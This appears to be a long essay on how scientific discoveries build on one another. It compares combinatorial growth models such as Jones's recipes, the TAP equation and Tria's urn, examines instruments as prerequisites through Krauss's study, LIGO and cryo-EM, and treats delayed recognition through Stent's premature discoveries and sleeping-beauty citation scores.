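An obvious objection is that nobody can test 2^N recipes, since a hundred ingredients already give about 10³⁰. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones treats this as part of the answer to the objection, because people can reject such combinations without trying them, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. The number of recipes worth serious thought might then grow only in line with the number of researchers. However, unlike a grandmaster, who can see the whole board, a drug company may need years of trials to learn that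 a promising molecule doesn't work.

Jones's model has very little depth. Every recipe is one step from the ingredients, so 100 ingredients and 10³⁰ recipes form a graph with two layers. Jones notes that the telephone and semiconductors had to come before the smartphone, and that the model allows for this because a finished idea can serve as an ingredient in later ones. But the model assigns no minimum time to any step. Its growth rate depends on how fast researchers work through ingredients, and under its equations a large enough group could work through every idea that had to precede the smartphone in a week.

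### How often inventors recombine

Combinations are common. Jones cites a finding by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas that the share of US patents that combine existing technologies in a new way rose from 50 per cent in the nineteenth century to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. New patents still use over 80 per cent of all the technologies ever developed. Both figures depend on how the patent office divides technology into classes.

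Chemistry provides a more natural set of ingredients. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, split patented anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, small clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in a new way and 13 per cent contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used. The share with new groups had been falling. But investors reacted more strongly to patents on drugs with new groups, and later patents cited them more often, perhaps partly because a new group can be used in many later drugs.

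Teng then fitted a model of competing firms to these data. Without recombination, growth in the model fell by 80 per cent at first and eventually to zero, because firms increasingly rediscovered groups that others already had. This result depends on assuming that really new groups keep getting harder to find.

The data show that chemists have many possible next steps, but not how long the chains of discoveries that led to a drug are. In Teng's classification, any combination of known groups is one step away, even if nobody would have thought of it without years of research on how earlier drugs affect the body.

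### The adjacent possible

If finished recipes can become ingredients, growth is far faster. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that people can make in one step from what already exists. Each new object enlarges it. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, say that the Space Shuttle was already in the adjacent possible when Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry in the early twentieth century. This stretches "one step", because the Shuttle also needed digital computers and many other things that did not exist yet.

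The TAP equation (for "theory of the adjacent possible") turns the idea into arithmetic. If M_t is the number of objects after t rounds, then

M_(t+1) = (1 − μ) × M_t + Σ α_i × C(M_t, i).

Here μ is the share of objects that fall out of use each round, C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from M_t, and α_i is the share of those combinations that people turn into new objects. The sum runs from i = 2 to M_t.

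In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) ran the equation assuming that no objects are lost and every possible combination is made. M objects have 2^M − M − 1 combinations of two or more, and each combination adds a new object, so each round turns M objects into 2^M − 1.

| Round | Objects | Inventions in the longest possible chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
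| 3 | 127 | 3 |
| 4 | About 10³⁸ | 4 |

After four rounds there are 10³⁸ objects, and none has a chain of more than four inventions behind it. A technology tree can therefore contain a vast number of inventions without being deep. If each round took ten years and there were enough inventors, they would make all 10³⁸ objects in forty years.

The equation also counts some objects repeatedly, because it includes the same combinations again every round. Correcting this gives 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, still in four rounds. If all eight billion people on Earth tested one combination a second, the corrected fourth round would take more than two years, and they could never finish the fifth. Neither version limits the number of inventors, though Cortês and colleagues suggest adding such a limit in future work.

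Instead, the equation slows invention by making α small. Suppose people start with two objects and make only 1 per cent of the possible combinations in each round, and nothing falls out of use. The number of objects then takes 85 rounds to pass ten billion. If people make 0.01 per cent, it takes 7,800 rounds. In both cases the number barely rises for most of that time, then rises extremely fast.

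The explosion is sudden because each extra object at least doubles the number of combinations. The second new object therefore takes at most half as long as the first, and the third at most half as long as the second. Reaching ten billion objects takes 85 rounds when starting with two objects but only four when starting with ten, so about 81 of the 85 rounds are spent getting from two objects to ten. The longest chain at that point can have at most eight inventions, and each of the remaining four rounds can add one more, so no chain ends up with more than about a dozen. A long period with little progress is therefore not a sign of a deep tree, since people in this model are mostly waiting for a rare combination to work.

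In some versions that use continuous time instead of rounds, the number of objects becomes infinite at a definite date. Steel and colleagues showed that if objects can also disappear at random, the number is certain either to become infinite in this way or to fall to zero. But a finite number of objects can produce only a finite number of new ones in any period, so an infinite number would require infinitely long chains whose steps take less and less time, with no lower limit. If every step takes at least a day, the number of objects can become extremely large but not infinite.

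Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, similarly argue that the equation produces infinite values only when it treats time as continuous rather than as separate rounds. They fitted versions of the equation to world population, economic output, milestones in the history of life and technology, and US patents.

The fits are less impressive than they look. A 1960 paper found that population had followed a curve that would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date, so a good fit to the past did not mean that the process would continue. Bellina and colleagues found that the total number of patents grew exponentially with the number of technology codes, as it should if each new code multiplies the possible combinations. But the number of codes rose almost linearly until 1980, while patents grew exponentially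 over time. Any two quantities that grow in these ways will have the same relationship.

### When most combinations fail

The TAP equation gives every combination of the same size the same chance of success. Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, in *Towards a physics of evolution*, instead assumed a fixed list of possible things, in which only certain pairs can produce anything. A thing can have several such pairs, any one of which is enough to make it.

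Invention can then stop for good. Suppose that every possible thing has five productive pairs on average. Under Hanel and colleagues' equation, people who start with 5 per cent of all possible things end up with only about 8 per cent, because the things they have made form too few productive pairs to keep the process going. If they start with 10 per cent, they have nearly everything after six rounds.

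So a field may stall because it has too few ingredients, even if it has no long chains. Once researchers had tried every pair, adding more researchers would not help, but a single discovery from outside the field might. But Hanel and colleagues placed the productive pairs at random, whereas real technologies are more likely to combine with related ones. Their model also has no limit on testing.

### Drawing novelties from an urn

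Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, modelled the adjacent possible in a way that they could compare with detailed data. Their model is an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for an idea, a word or a song. Someone draws a ball at random, records its colour, and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, so familiar things become more likely to come up again. If that colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn, which represent the possibilities that the novelty has opened up.

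The model predicts how quickly new colours appear. Let D be the number of different colours drawn so far. Each first appearance uses up one unseen colour and adds ν + 1, so the urn contains about νD unseen colours. After t draws, it also contains about ρt extra copies. If ρ is larger than ν, these copies eventually make up almost the whole urn, and the probability that the next draw is new is roughly

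νD / (ρt).

D therefore grows as t^(ν/ρ). If ν is 1 and ρ is 2, D grows with the square root of the number of draws, so finding ten times as many novelties takes a hundred times as many draws. The number of different words in a text grows in the same way, a pattern linguists call Heaps' law. If ν is larger than ρ, new colours keep arriving at a steady rate.

The same two numbers also determine how often each colour appears. The frequency of the Rth most common colour should be proportional to R^(−ρ/ν), a form of Zipf's law. Ignoring the minus sign, the two exponents should therefore multiply to one.

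Tria and colleagues tested this on words in books, songs played on the music site Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags on web pages. All four approximately followed both laws, and the exponents matched for the rarer items. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) gives an exponent for new items of 0.45 for books and 0.78 for tags. Herbert Simon's older model, in which new words arrive with a fixed probability, cannot produce this slowdown in the arrival of new items.

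They also checked whether one novelty leads to others like it. Songs by the same artist, for example, appeared closer together in the real order than in a shuffled one. The basic urn does not explain this, because it is no more likely to produce a ball related to the last one than any other ball. A second version explains it by giving the balls themes and favouring the current theme.

Even so, the data are very different from scientific discoveries. Someone hearing a song for the first time didn't have to wait for anyone to make it possible. Two of the four data sets include things that were new to everyone, but these were Wikipedia pages and tags. Researchers have proposed another mechanism for language that also produces both laws, so the match does not show that novelties trigger each other as the urn assumes. The urn also gives the oldest colours a permanent advantage, and *Waves of novelties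 in the expansion into the adjacent possible* points out that later ideas therefore never displace them.

The urn model of Tria and colleagues implies a figure for depth, though they did not measure it. If arrows run from each novelty to the colours it adds, and each novelty adds two, the arrows form a random binary search tree, because every unseen ball is equally likely to be the next novelty. The longest chain in such a tree grows with the logarithm of the tree's size, and is roughly 50 for a million novelties. Chains in Price's model of citations grow in the same way.

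But each colour in the urn has only one prerequisite, so the urn cannot represent a discovery that needs several earlier results at once, as the mRNA vaccines did. Tria and colleagues say that recombination happens inside a "black box" in their model.

### Circuits that evolved from one component

The economist Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak simulated recombination in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). The technologies in their model are logic circuits, which turn patterns of ones and zeros into other patterns. The program usually started with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. At each step it picked two to twelve existing components and wired them together at random.

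The program also had a list of goals, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. It kept a new circuit that came closer to a goal than any earlier circuit, or that did the same job as an earlier one more efficiently. It could then use the new circuit as a component. A circuit could therefore be worth keeping even if it gave some wrong answers.

Within 250,000 steps, the program had built circuits that could add two four-digit binary numbers. With a shorter list of goals, all useful for addition, it built an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. An eight-digit adder is one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so the program had practically no chance of finding it by random wiring alone.

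The program's success depended on intermediate goals. One was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed that goal and kept the others, the program failed to make even a two-digit adder in a million steps. Arthur infers in *An Experiment in Evolution* that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication.

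The full adder wasn't a strict prerequisite, however. When it was on the list of goals, the program sometimes made a two-digit adder first. The goal helped even before any circuit had met it, because it led the program to keep partly successful full adders, which were also useful components for the two-digit adder.

The eight-digit adder also did not have to come at the end of a long chain. Seven full adders and two simpler gates are enough to build one, and the program could combine up to twelve components at once, so it could have built the adder from those parts in a single step. But it was very unlikely to connect them correctly by chance, and smaller adders gave it an easier route with more steps. An engineer who knows how to add numbers column by column could design the whole thing at once. As with lemmas in a proof, some of the depth comes from the limits of whoever is doing the work.

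The order of invention also varied between runs. NOT is a simpler function than IMPLY, but in some runs the program made IMPLY first and used it in many later circuits until simpler components replaced it. Someone who saw only one such run might conclude that those circuits depended on IMPLY.

With a longer list of goals, the program produced a wider range of circuits but took longer to reach any particular complicated one. Some runs with the general list took more than 675,000 steps to produce a four-digit adder, probably because the larger collection of parts made the program less likely to pick the ones it needed.

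Real inventors rarely combine parts at random, so the simulation is better evidence about blind search than about engineering. The simulation worked best when complicated goals repeated simple patterns, as addition does. When Arthur and Polak set arbitrary functions as goals, the program often failed to reach them. Randomly chosen intermediate goals also helped less than the usual ones.

### What the models say about depth

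The models agree that possible combinations soon outnumber anything people could test. They differ in what this means for chains of discoveries.

| Model | Depth | Width | Testing | Supporting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | At most one layer per round of pairing | Grows with the square of the number of ideas | Limits growth | Recombination is common in drugs and patents |
| Jones | Has no effect on growth | 2^N recipes | Limits growth | Rising numbers of patents and papers |
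| Cortês and colleagues | A few layers can contain almost unlimited objects | Explodes | No limit | Fits to population, output and patents |
| Hanel and colleagues | Invention stalls or finishes within a few rounds | Depends on the number of productive pairs | No limit | None on invention |
| Tria and colleagues | Grows with the logarithm of the number of novelties | Grows steadily with each novelty | No failed tests | Words, songs, tags and Wikipedia edits |
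| Arthur and Polak | Depends on which intermediate steps earn a reward | Any 2 to 12 components | Most tests fail | Simulation only |

None of the supporting data records what each discovery required or how long it took once its prerequisites existed. A thousand patents could produce the same curve whether they formed one long chain or were separate inventions. The data are therefore more useful for studying how many discoveries people make than for estimating the shortest time those discoveries could have taken.

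The first two rows are also in tension with the third. If people are short of testing capacity, they will leave most of the adjacent possible untested, and a deep result may come long after its prerequisites exist. Extra researchers can shorten that delay. In the TAP equation with every combination made, the only delay is the time each round takes.

### AI as a way to search combinations

AI could relieve the shortage of testing capacity by predicting which combinations are worth trying. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl built a growth model based on this idea in 2019. Jones notes that they had to assume a diminishing effect to avoid explosive growth. As the number of combinations rises, each further 1 per cent increase raises the number of new ideas by a smaller percentage, which eventually falls almost to zero. This would happen, for example, if new ideas depended on the logarithm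 of the number of combinations, so that each doubling of combinations added the same number of ideas.

A field has much more to gain from a wider search if a few of its ideas are vastly better than the rest. Suppose that AI lets people test a thousand times as many recipes. In Jones's model with an exponential tail, this improves the best recipe by the same amount as adding ten ingredients, because each ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes and 2^10 is about 1,000. For a field that already has 100 ingredients, that is a gain of 10 per cent. With a Pareto tail and β equal to 2, the best recipe becomes about 32 times better.

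Teng argues that if most innovation is recombination, policymakers should favour tools that search for combinations, such as AI, but if new ingredients are essential, they should put basic research first. The anti-allergy drugs suggest that searching known groups would cover most of what companies have recently patented. Such a search would miss the drugs with new groups, which investors valued more highly and which could lead to further combinations.

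A search tool can also reduce the number of steps. Arthur and Polak's program went through smaller adders because it could not guess the wiring of a large one. A program that guessed well could go straight from the full adder to the eight-digit adder, but it could skip the smaller adders only if they were just aids to the search. It would still need full adders, or some other way of carrying digits between columns, as parts for the larger circuit.

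In the example of pairs, an AI system that raised the limit from 10,000 tests a year to 100,000 would let researchers exceed 2,000 ideas in year six instead of year 20. Removing the limit would save only one more year. To go faster, they would have to finish each test in less than a year, or find useful ideas that didn't depend on the previous year's results.

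## Instruments that must exist before discoveries can be made

Scientists cannot test some ideas until a suitable instrument exists. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves, ripples in space-time, in 1916, but physicists did not detect one directly until 2015. A typical detectable wave changes the length of a four-kilometre tube by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, several hundred times less than the width of a proton. More thought about Einstein's equations could not have shown whether any waves were reaching Earth. In the 1970s astronomers found indirect evidence of the waves in the shrinking orbit of two collapsed stars, but they needed a large radio telescope to do so.

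A single instrument can also make many discoveries possible, often ones nobody had in mind. Kellermann (2009) observes in *The exploration of the unknown* that the designers of big telescopes have traditionally failed to predict what their telescopes would become known for.

Suppose one team takes ten years to build an instrument, which then makes 50 results possible, each needing one team for a year. The total work is 60 team-years and the critical path is 11 years. Fifty teams would finish in 11 years, and 5,000 teams would be no faster. Building the instrument twice as fast would save five years. Mathematicians can sometimes avoid such a wait by assuming a lemma and proving it later. Physicists can't assume the measurements of an unfinished detector, although they can write software for it while they wait.

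### Krauss's 761 discoveries

Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics has made the broadest case that tools come before discoveries. In *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), he examined 761 major discoveries. These were all 533 that won Nobel Prizes in science from 1901 to 2022, and 228 others from seven books on the greatest scientists and their discoveries. Krauss classified each discovery mainly by reading the publication that announced it, and found that every one used a "sophisticated" method or instrument.

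A second, stronger claim is that each discovery relied on a *new* method or tool. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) counts a tool as new if it was recently developed and the discoverers were the first to apply it to their problem. AcademicJobs, a careers site that summarised the main journal paper, reports that the discoverers adopted somebody else's tool in 47 per cent of the Nobel discoveries and invented their own in 25 per cent, and that the tool was itself the discovery in the other 28 per cent.

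The wait between a tool and the discoveries it makes possible seems to have shrunk. Krauss puts the average at 30 years in the nineteenth century, 21 in the first half of the twentieth, 10 in the second half, and 6 most recently. AcademicJobs reports that 51 per cent of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool they depended on.

These results are weaker than they sound, partly because the sample leaves out failures, as the histories of successful drugs did. Krauss admits that we see only the methods that reach publication. The list is therefore poor evidence for Krauss's claim that a major new tool sharply raises the chance of a discovery. Testing that claim would require a list of tools that includes the disappointing ones. It would also help to know how often ordinary papers use new tools. Statistical methods contributed to 62 per cent of the major discoveries, but a great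 many ordinary papers use statistics too.

The definition of a tool is a bigger problem. It includes mathematics, so Roger Penrose's proof about black holes counts as tool-based, and so does the Nash equilibrium from game theory. About 6 per cent of the 761 discoveries involved no observation or experiment. Krauss's *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods* (2024) counts new game theory methods as the tool that opened up information economics. If mathematics, statistics and laboratory equipment all qualify, it is hard to imagine a modern discovery that used no tool. Requiring the tool to be new to the problem doesn't help much, because the first person to solve a problem has usually applied something new to it. Where the discovery was itself a tool, the result is true by definition.

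The gap may also be shrinking simply because new tools arrive more often. Suppose a field gets a new tool every 20 years and makes discoveries at random times. The average discovery will come 10 years after the latest tool. If tools start arriving every 8 years, the average gap falls to 4 years, even if the tools have nothing to do with the discoveries.

These objections don't undermine the narrower claim that a few physical techniques have each made many discoveries possible. Krauss's ten most productive tools include the electron microscope, the laser and X-ray diffraction, and each contributed to at least four later Nobel discoveries. The polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, contributed to ten. CAS, a chemical information service, grouped the prizes differently and found that over the last 40 years the chemistry prize has most often gone to new research methods.

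Some tools depend on other tools. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge in 1924. By 1930, his student Arne Tiselius had used one while developing electrophoresis, another way of separating proteins.

Most of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money, though these figures seem to cover materials rather than salaries. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929. A first version can therefore be quick to build, and construction only becomes a long step when no small version will do. Such cases may be becoming more common. *Big and Small* (2010) plots the Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy against the size of the instrument or group behind them, and finds that large facilities have become more important over time. But there were only ten such discoveries, and the sizes are the author's judgement.

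### Gravitational waves

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, detected gravitational waves in 2015 at its sites in Washington State and Louisiana. At each site, a laser beam splits in two, travels along perpendicular four-kilometre arms, and recombines after reflecting off hanging mirrors. A passing wave lengthens one arm relative to the other, which changes the pattern of the recombined light.

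For four decades after Einstein predicted gravitational waves, theorists weren't sure that they were real. *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection* (Saulson, 2019) describes how Felix Pirani settled the matter at a conference in 1957 by showing that a wave would measurably change the distance between free objects. Joseph Weber, who was in the audience, began work almost at once on a detector, an aluminium cylinder that should ring when a wave passed. Weber reported signals in 1969, but by 1974 several other groups had looked for them and found nothing.

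Two Soviet physicists had already suggested using an interferometer in 1962, according to *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016). Lasers were only two years old and still very unstable. Robert Forward built the first prototype by 1971, and *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) reports that it was about as sensitive as Weber's cylinder. The next year Rainer Weiss of MIT analysed the sources of noise that a large interferometer would face. Weiss showed that size was the great advantage. The change in length is

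ΔL = h × L,

where h is the strength of the wave and L is the length of the detector. Most kinds of noise don't grow with L, so a longer detector hears the wave more clearly. A cylinder has to be about a metre long to ring at the right pitch, whereas an interferometer can have arms of several kilometres.

| Years | Main work | What the project was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1991 | Prototypes, design studies and proposals | Better lasers, proof that the engineering would work, and money |
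| 1991–1999 | Choosing the sites and building Initial LIGO | Construction, which began in 1994 |
| 1999–2005 | Bringing the detectors to their planned sensitivity | Finding and removing sources of noise |
| 2005–2010 | Observing, without a detection | Approval of the next version (2008) and the end of the planned observations |
| 2010–2015 | Installing and tuning Advanced LIGO | Construction, then noise again |

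Lack of funding caused some of the early delay. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) notes that the US National Science Foundation turned down Weiss's first proposal in 1972. But nobody yet knew how sensitive a detector had to be. That became clearer in 1978, when Paul Clark calculated that pairs of merging neutron stars were a more dependable source than exploding stars. Here thinking did speed up progress, because Clark's calculation gave the builders a target.

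A 1983 design study by Weiss, Saulson and a colleague predicted a noise level very close to what Advanced LIGO achieved in 2015. Physicists therefore knew roughly what to build 32 years before it worked, but they lacked the parts. The study assumed a 100-watt laser and a system that actively cancelled ground vibrations, whereas the proposal that won funding specified only 5 watts and passive springs. By 1999, a much more powerful laser seemed within reach, and engineers had learned to hang the mirrors on glass fibres using a joining technique developed for an unrelated satellite, Gravity Probe B.

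Initial LIGO, the weaker first version, was unlikely to detect a merger. According to the 1983 study, seeing ten mergers a year would require a range of about 500 million light-years. Initial LIGO was supposed to reach about 100 million. A fifth of the distance means 1/125 of the volume, or about one merger every twelve years. The proposal openly acknowledged this, and Saulson finds it remarkable that anyone approved it. The American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (2016) explains that Initial LIGO was built anyway because the jump from prototypes to the final detectors seemed too big to make in one step.

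A lot of work did run in parallel. The National Science Foundation paid for colder, more sensitive versions of Weber's cylinders while it also funded interferometers. French and Italian physicists built a detector called Virgo on nearly the same schedule as LIGO. German reunification absorbed the money a German-British team needed for a full-sized detector, so the team built a 600-metre one, which became a test site for new techniques. LIGO's scientists finished a design for the second version in 1999 and asked for the money in 2003, two years before the first version reached its planned sensitivity.

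*Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves and New Era* (2018) dates the first round of construction to 1994–1999 and the installation of Advanced LIGO to 2010–2014. Together these took about nine of the 43 years from Weiss's analysis to the detection. If faster thinking had made everything else instantaneous, the project would have gone 4.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. That estimate may be too low, because a team that already understood all the noise might have skipped Initial LIGO and built only once. It may also be too high, because the years outside construction include making better lasers and running the detectors, which take more than thought.

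### Cryo-electron microscopy

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) shows the shapes of proteins by firing electrons at frozen samples. Its development needed no single project on LIGO's scale. Ernst Ruska built an early electron microscope in 1933 for about 500 Reichsmarks, or $2,800 today, but routine pictures of proteins in near-atomic detail took another 80 years.

Proteins are hard to image with an electron microscope. The vacuum inside dries them out and the beam destroys them. A beam weak enough to leave them intact gives very faint pictures. Groups in several countries worked on different parts of the problem, mostly at the same time.

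| Part | Early work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen samples | Kenneth Taylor and Robert Glaeser show that frozen protein crystals keep their fine structure (1974) | Jacques Dubochet's group freezes water too fast for ice crystals to form, and photographs viruses in it (1981–1984) |
| Combining faint pictures | Joachim Frank proposes averaging many images of the same molecule (1975) | Better statistical software (2012) |
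| Proof that fine detail is possible | Richard Henderson and Nigel Unwin map a membrane protein from thin crystals (1975) | Henderson's group reaches near-atomic detail with the same protein (1990) |
| Detectors | Researchers test chips that record electrons directly (early 2000s) | Companies sell them to laboratories (about 2012) |

The first two parts were usable by the mid-1980s, and Henderson calculated in 1995 that the physics allowed near-atomic detail without crystals, but pictures of most proteins remained blurry. All the parts are necessary, so the worst one limits the detail, and by the 2000s that was increasingly the detector. Photographic film was sharp but slow to use, because someone had to develop and scan every picture. Digital cameras turned the electrons into light before recording the image, which blurred it.

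A direct electron detector avoids that conversion. It is also fast enough to record a film instead of a single picture, so software can correct for the sample's movement under the beam. Building one required the same basic kind of chip used in phone cameras, which engineers developed in the 1990s, but the chip also had to survive constant bombardment by electrons. The wait was therefore mainly for physics and manufacturing, though a small market probably gave companies little reason to hurry.

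Results followed almost immediately. In 2013, researchers in San Francisco published the structure of TRPV1, the protein that senses heat and chilli. Scientists had been unable to determine it with the older method of growing crystals and studying them with X-rays. Dubochet, Frank and Henderson shared the 2017 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By then, DW reported, biologists were using cryo-EM to study pathogens such as the Zika virus.

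Not every such structure strictly required the new detectors. A few groups had already reached similar detail for viruses using film, because a virus shell repeats the same proteins many times and each picture therefore contains many copies to average. Researchers had solved the structures of many other proteins with X-rays decades earlier, and software such as AlphaFold now predicts many structures without a microscope. But in 2010, laboratories had few practical alternatives for a large, irregular protein that wouldn't crystallise.

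### Shortening the wait

Cryo-EM advanced quickly after 2012 partly because the equipment was modular, so laboratories could fit a new detector to a microscope they already owned. Biohub, a research organisation in California, wants to go further and design electron microscopes, light microscopes and other imaging tools to work together from the start. This should help when one weak part limits the whole system.

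Upgrading an instrument gradually helps less when every part needs replacing. LIGO originally planned to upgrade gradually, but a committee of physicists urged the team to make one large upgrade instead, and many of LIGO's own experts thought this would be easier. Each separate upgrade would have meant another shutdown and another search for sources of noise. Advanced LIGO kept the sites and the long vacuum tubes and replaced nearly everything else.

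Trying competing designs in parallel is expensive, but it can save decades. In 1974, nobody could be sure whether cold cylinders or interferometers would detect gravitational waves. If funders had backed only the cylinders until they failed, serious work on interferometers might not have started until the 1990s.

Making copies of an instrument cheaper mostly helps after the first one works. A hundred cryo-EM laboratories can study a hundred proteins at once. Copies of Initial LIGO would have helped much less with the first detection of gravitational waves, because combining N identical detectors improves sensitivity by at most a factor of √N. Matching the tenfold improvement planned for Advanced LIGO would have taken a hundred copies.

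AI can already help design instruments. In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published gravitational-wave detector layouts found by a search algorithm, some of which outperformed the best human designs in simulation. *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a review of Krauss's book in Nature, suggests that designing instruments may be AI's most important contribution to science. That seems plausible for tools like Krauss's ten, which were cheap to make once somebody had the idea. For LIGO, a better layout in 1983 would have saved little time, because the lasers and suspensions to build it didn't exist. AI would have been more useful for inventing those parts, or for tracking down the noise that took six years to remove from the first detectors.

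Neither kind of help shortens the wait for money. Getting a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months, according to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. For Advanced LIGO, five years passed between the first proposal and approval. Some of that delay was reasonable, since the first version of LIGO hadn't reached its planned sensitivity when the proposal was submitted. A funder willing to accept more risk could have approved it sooner without any new technology.

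## Premature discoveries and the delay before results are used

LIGO's builders lost years waiting for money before they had detected anything. Time can also pass after a discovery, during the absorption lag between a result's publication and its use by others. The twenty-year minimum for a chain of twenty one-year steps holds only if each result can be used immediately. If people took another year to notice, believe and learn each result before building on it, the minimum would be 39 years.

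### Discoveries ahead of their time

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent defined a discovery as premature if no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. This definition doesn't depend on how people reacted, so calling a discovery "ahead of its time" in this sense can help explain why people ignored it, rather than just restating that they did.

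Stent's main example is Oswald Avery's work on bacteria that cause pneumonia. One harmless strain could no longer make the capsule that protects the normal, dangerous strain. In 1944 Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA from the dangerous strain could restore this ability, which was strong evidence that genes consist of DNA. But at a 1950 symposium where leading geneticists surveyed their field's first fifty years, only one of the 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to Avery's result, and that essayist doubted whether the DNA was pure.

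Most biologists at the time believed that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, which would have made it as repetitive as starch and unable to carry information. By 1950, Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units differ between species. In 1952, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 per cent of its DNA enters the cell and at least 80 per cent of its protein stays outside. Opinion changed within months, and James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix the following year.

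On this account, explaining heredity by DNA required both Avery's result and Chargaff's, and for several years only Avery's existed. The wait might have been shorter if more chemists had measured DNA, but not if more geneticists had read Avery's paper. The reaction to Hershey and Chase's experiment supports this, because it convinced people at once despite being arguably less clean than Avery's. However, Hershey was also a prominent member of the group of virus researchers who most needed convincing, which probably helped.

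Some scientists built on Avery's result immediately. Chargaff later wrote that it had made him turn his laboratory to DNA, and it inspired Joshua Lederberg, who discovered in 1946 that bacteria exchange genes. If Avery's paper prompted Chargaff's measurements, which later made the result believable, then part of the apparent neglect was the time Chargaff needed to make them.

Gregor Mendel reported in 1865 that peas inherit traits in separate units, but biologists took little notice until 1900. Stent points out that nobody then knew of anything in a cell that could correspond to these units, and that few biologists used statistics. By the end of the century, microscopists had seen how chromosomes divide, which gave the units a plausible physical basis. Another explanation for the neglect is that Mendel was an obscure monk in a remote monastery. Either explanation would account for it, so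 Mendel's case can't be used to choose between them. Avery's case is more informative because geneticists widely discussed his work, yet most made little use of it for eight years.

The historian Robert Olby raised a different objection in 1979, arguing that Mendel was mainly studying whether hybrids could form new species and had no clear notion of paired genes. If Olby is right, the 1865 paper did not contain everything later biologists read into it, and biologists spent some of the 35 years working out what it implied.

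A premature result can stay neglected even after the knowledge needed to accept it becomes available. In 1914–16 the chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He had good experimental evidence, but the theory conflicted with the new electrical view of matter. Quantum mechanics removed the conflict in the 1930s, but by then chemists had dismissed the theory so firmly that nobody revived it until the 1950s. Roughly half of the forty-year delay was therefore due to a missing prerequisite, and the rest was avoidable.

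Many claims that conflict with accepted knowledge are wrong. Around 1960, psychologists began reporting that they could transfer a memory from a trained animal to an untrained one by injecting it with, or feeding it, an extract of the trained animal's tissue. Stent noted that the experiments were hard to repeat and that few brain researchers had even tried, because nothing they knew could explain such a result. According to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims. Polanyi, despite his own experience, agreed that scientists need a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted view. That presumption saves time on false claims but delays some true ones, and a handful of famous cases can't show which effect is larger.

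### Sleeping beauties

Citation researchers look for "sleeping beauties", papers that attract few citations for years and then many, to find out how common delayed recognition is. Earlier studies had to choose thresholds for the number of years and citations. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) avoided these thresholds by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient B.

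Let c_t be the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and let m be the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line from the first year's citations to the peak:

ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t/m.

For each year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, and divide it by that number, or by 1 if there were none. B is the total:

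B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t).

Suppose a paper has no citations in years 0 to 9 and then 20 in year 10. The line rises by two citations a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 in year 9, then 0 in year 10. They add up to 90.

| Citations up to the peak | B |
|---|---|
| None in years 0–9, then 20 in year 10 | 90 |
| One a year, then 20 in year 10 | 85.5 |
| Two a year, then 20 in year 10 | 40.5 |
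| None in years 0–19, then 20 in year 20 | 190 |
| A steady rise from none to 20 in year 10 | 0 |

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers published over more than a century. Most scores were low, and the distribution was continuous, with no cutoff separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Late recognition after a long delay is rare. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), van Raan and Winnink examined medical papers that averaged at most one citation a year for their first five years. Only about one in a thousand went on to average at least five a year for the next five. Awakenings were roughly eight times rarer when the sleep was twice as long.

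A paper can also have a high score even if researchers were already using its result. One of the highest scores, 3,978, belongs to a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, which "awoke" in 2002. It introduced the idea behind principal component analysis, a way of summarising many related measurements with a few numbers. Harold Hotelling developed the method again in 1933, and researchers used it for decades without citing Pearson.

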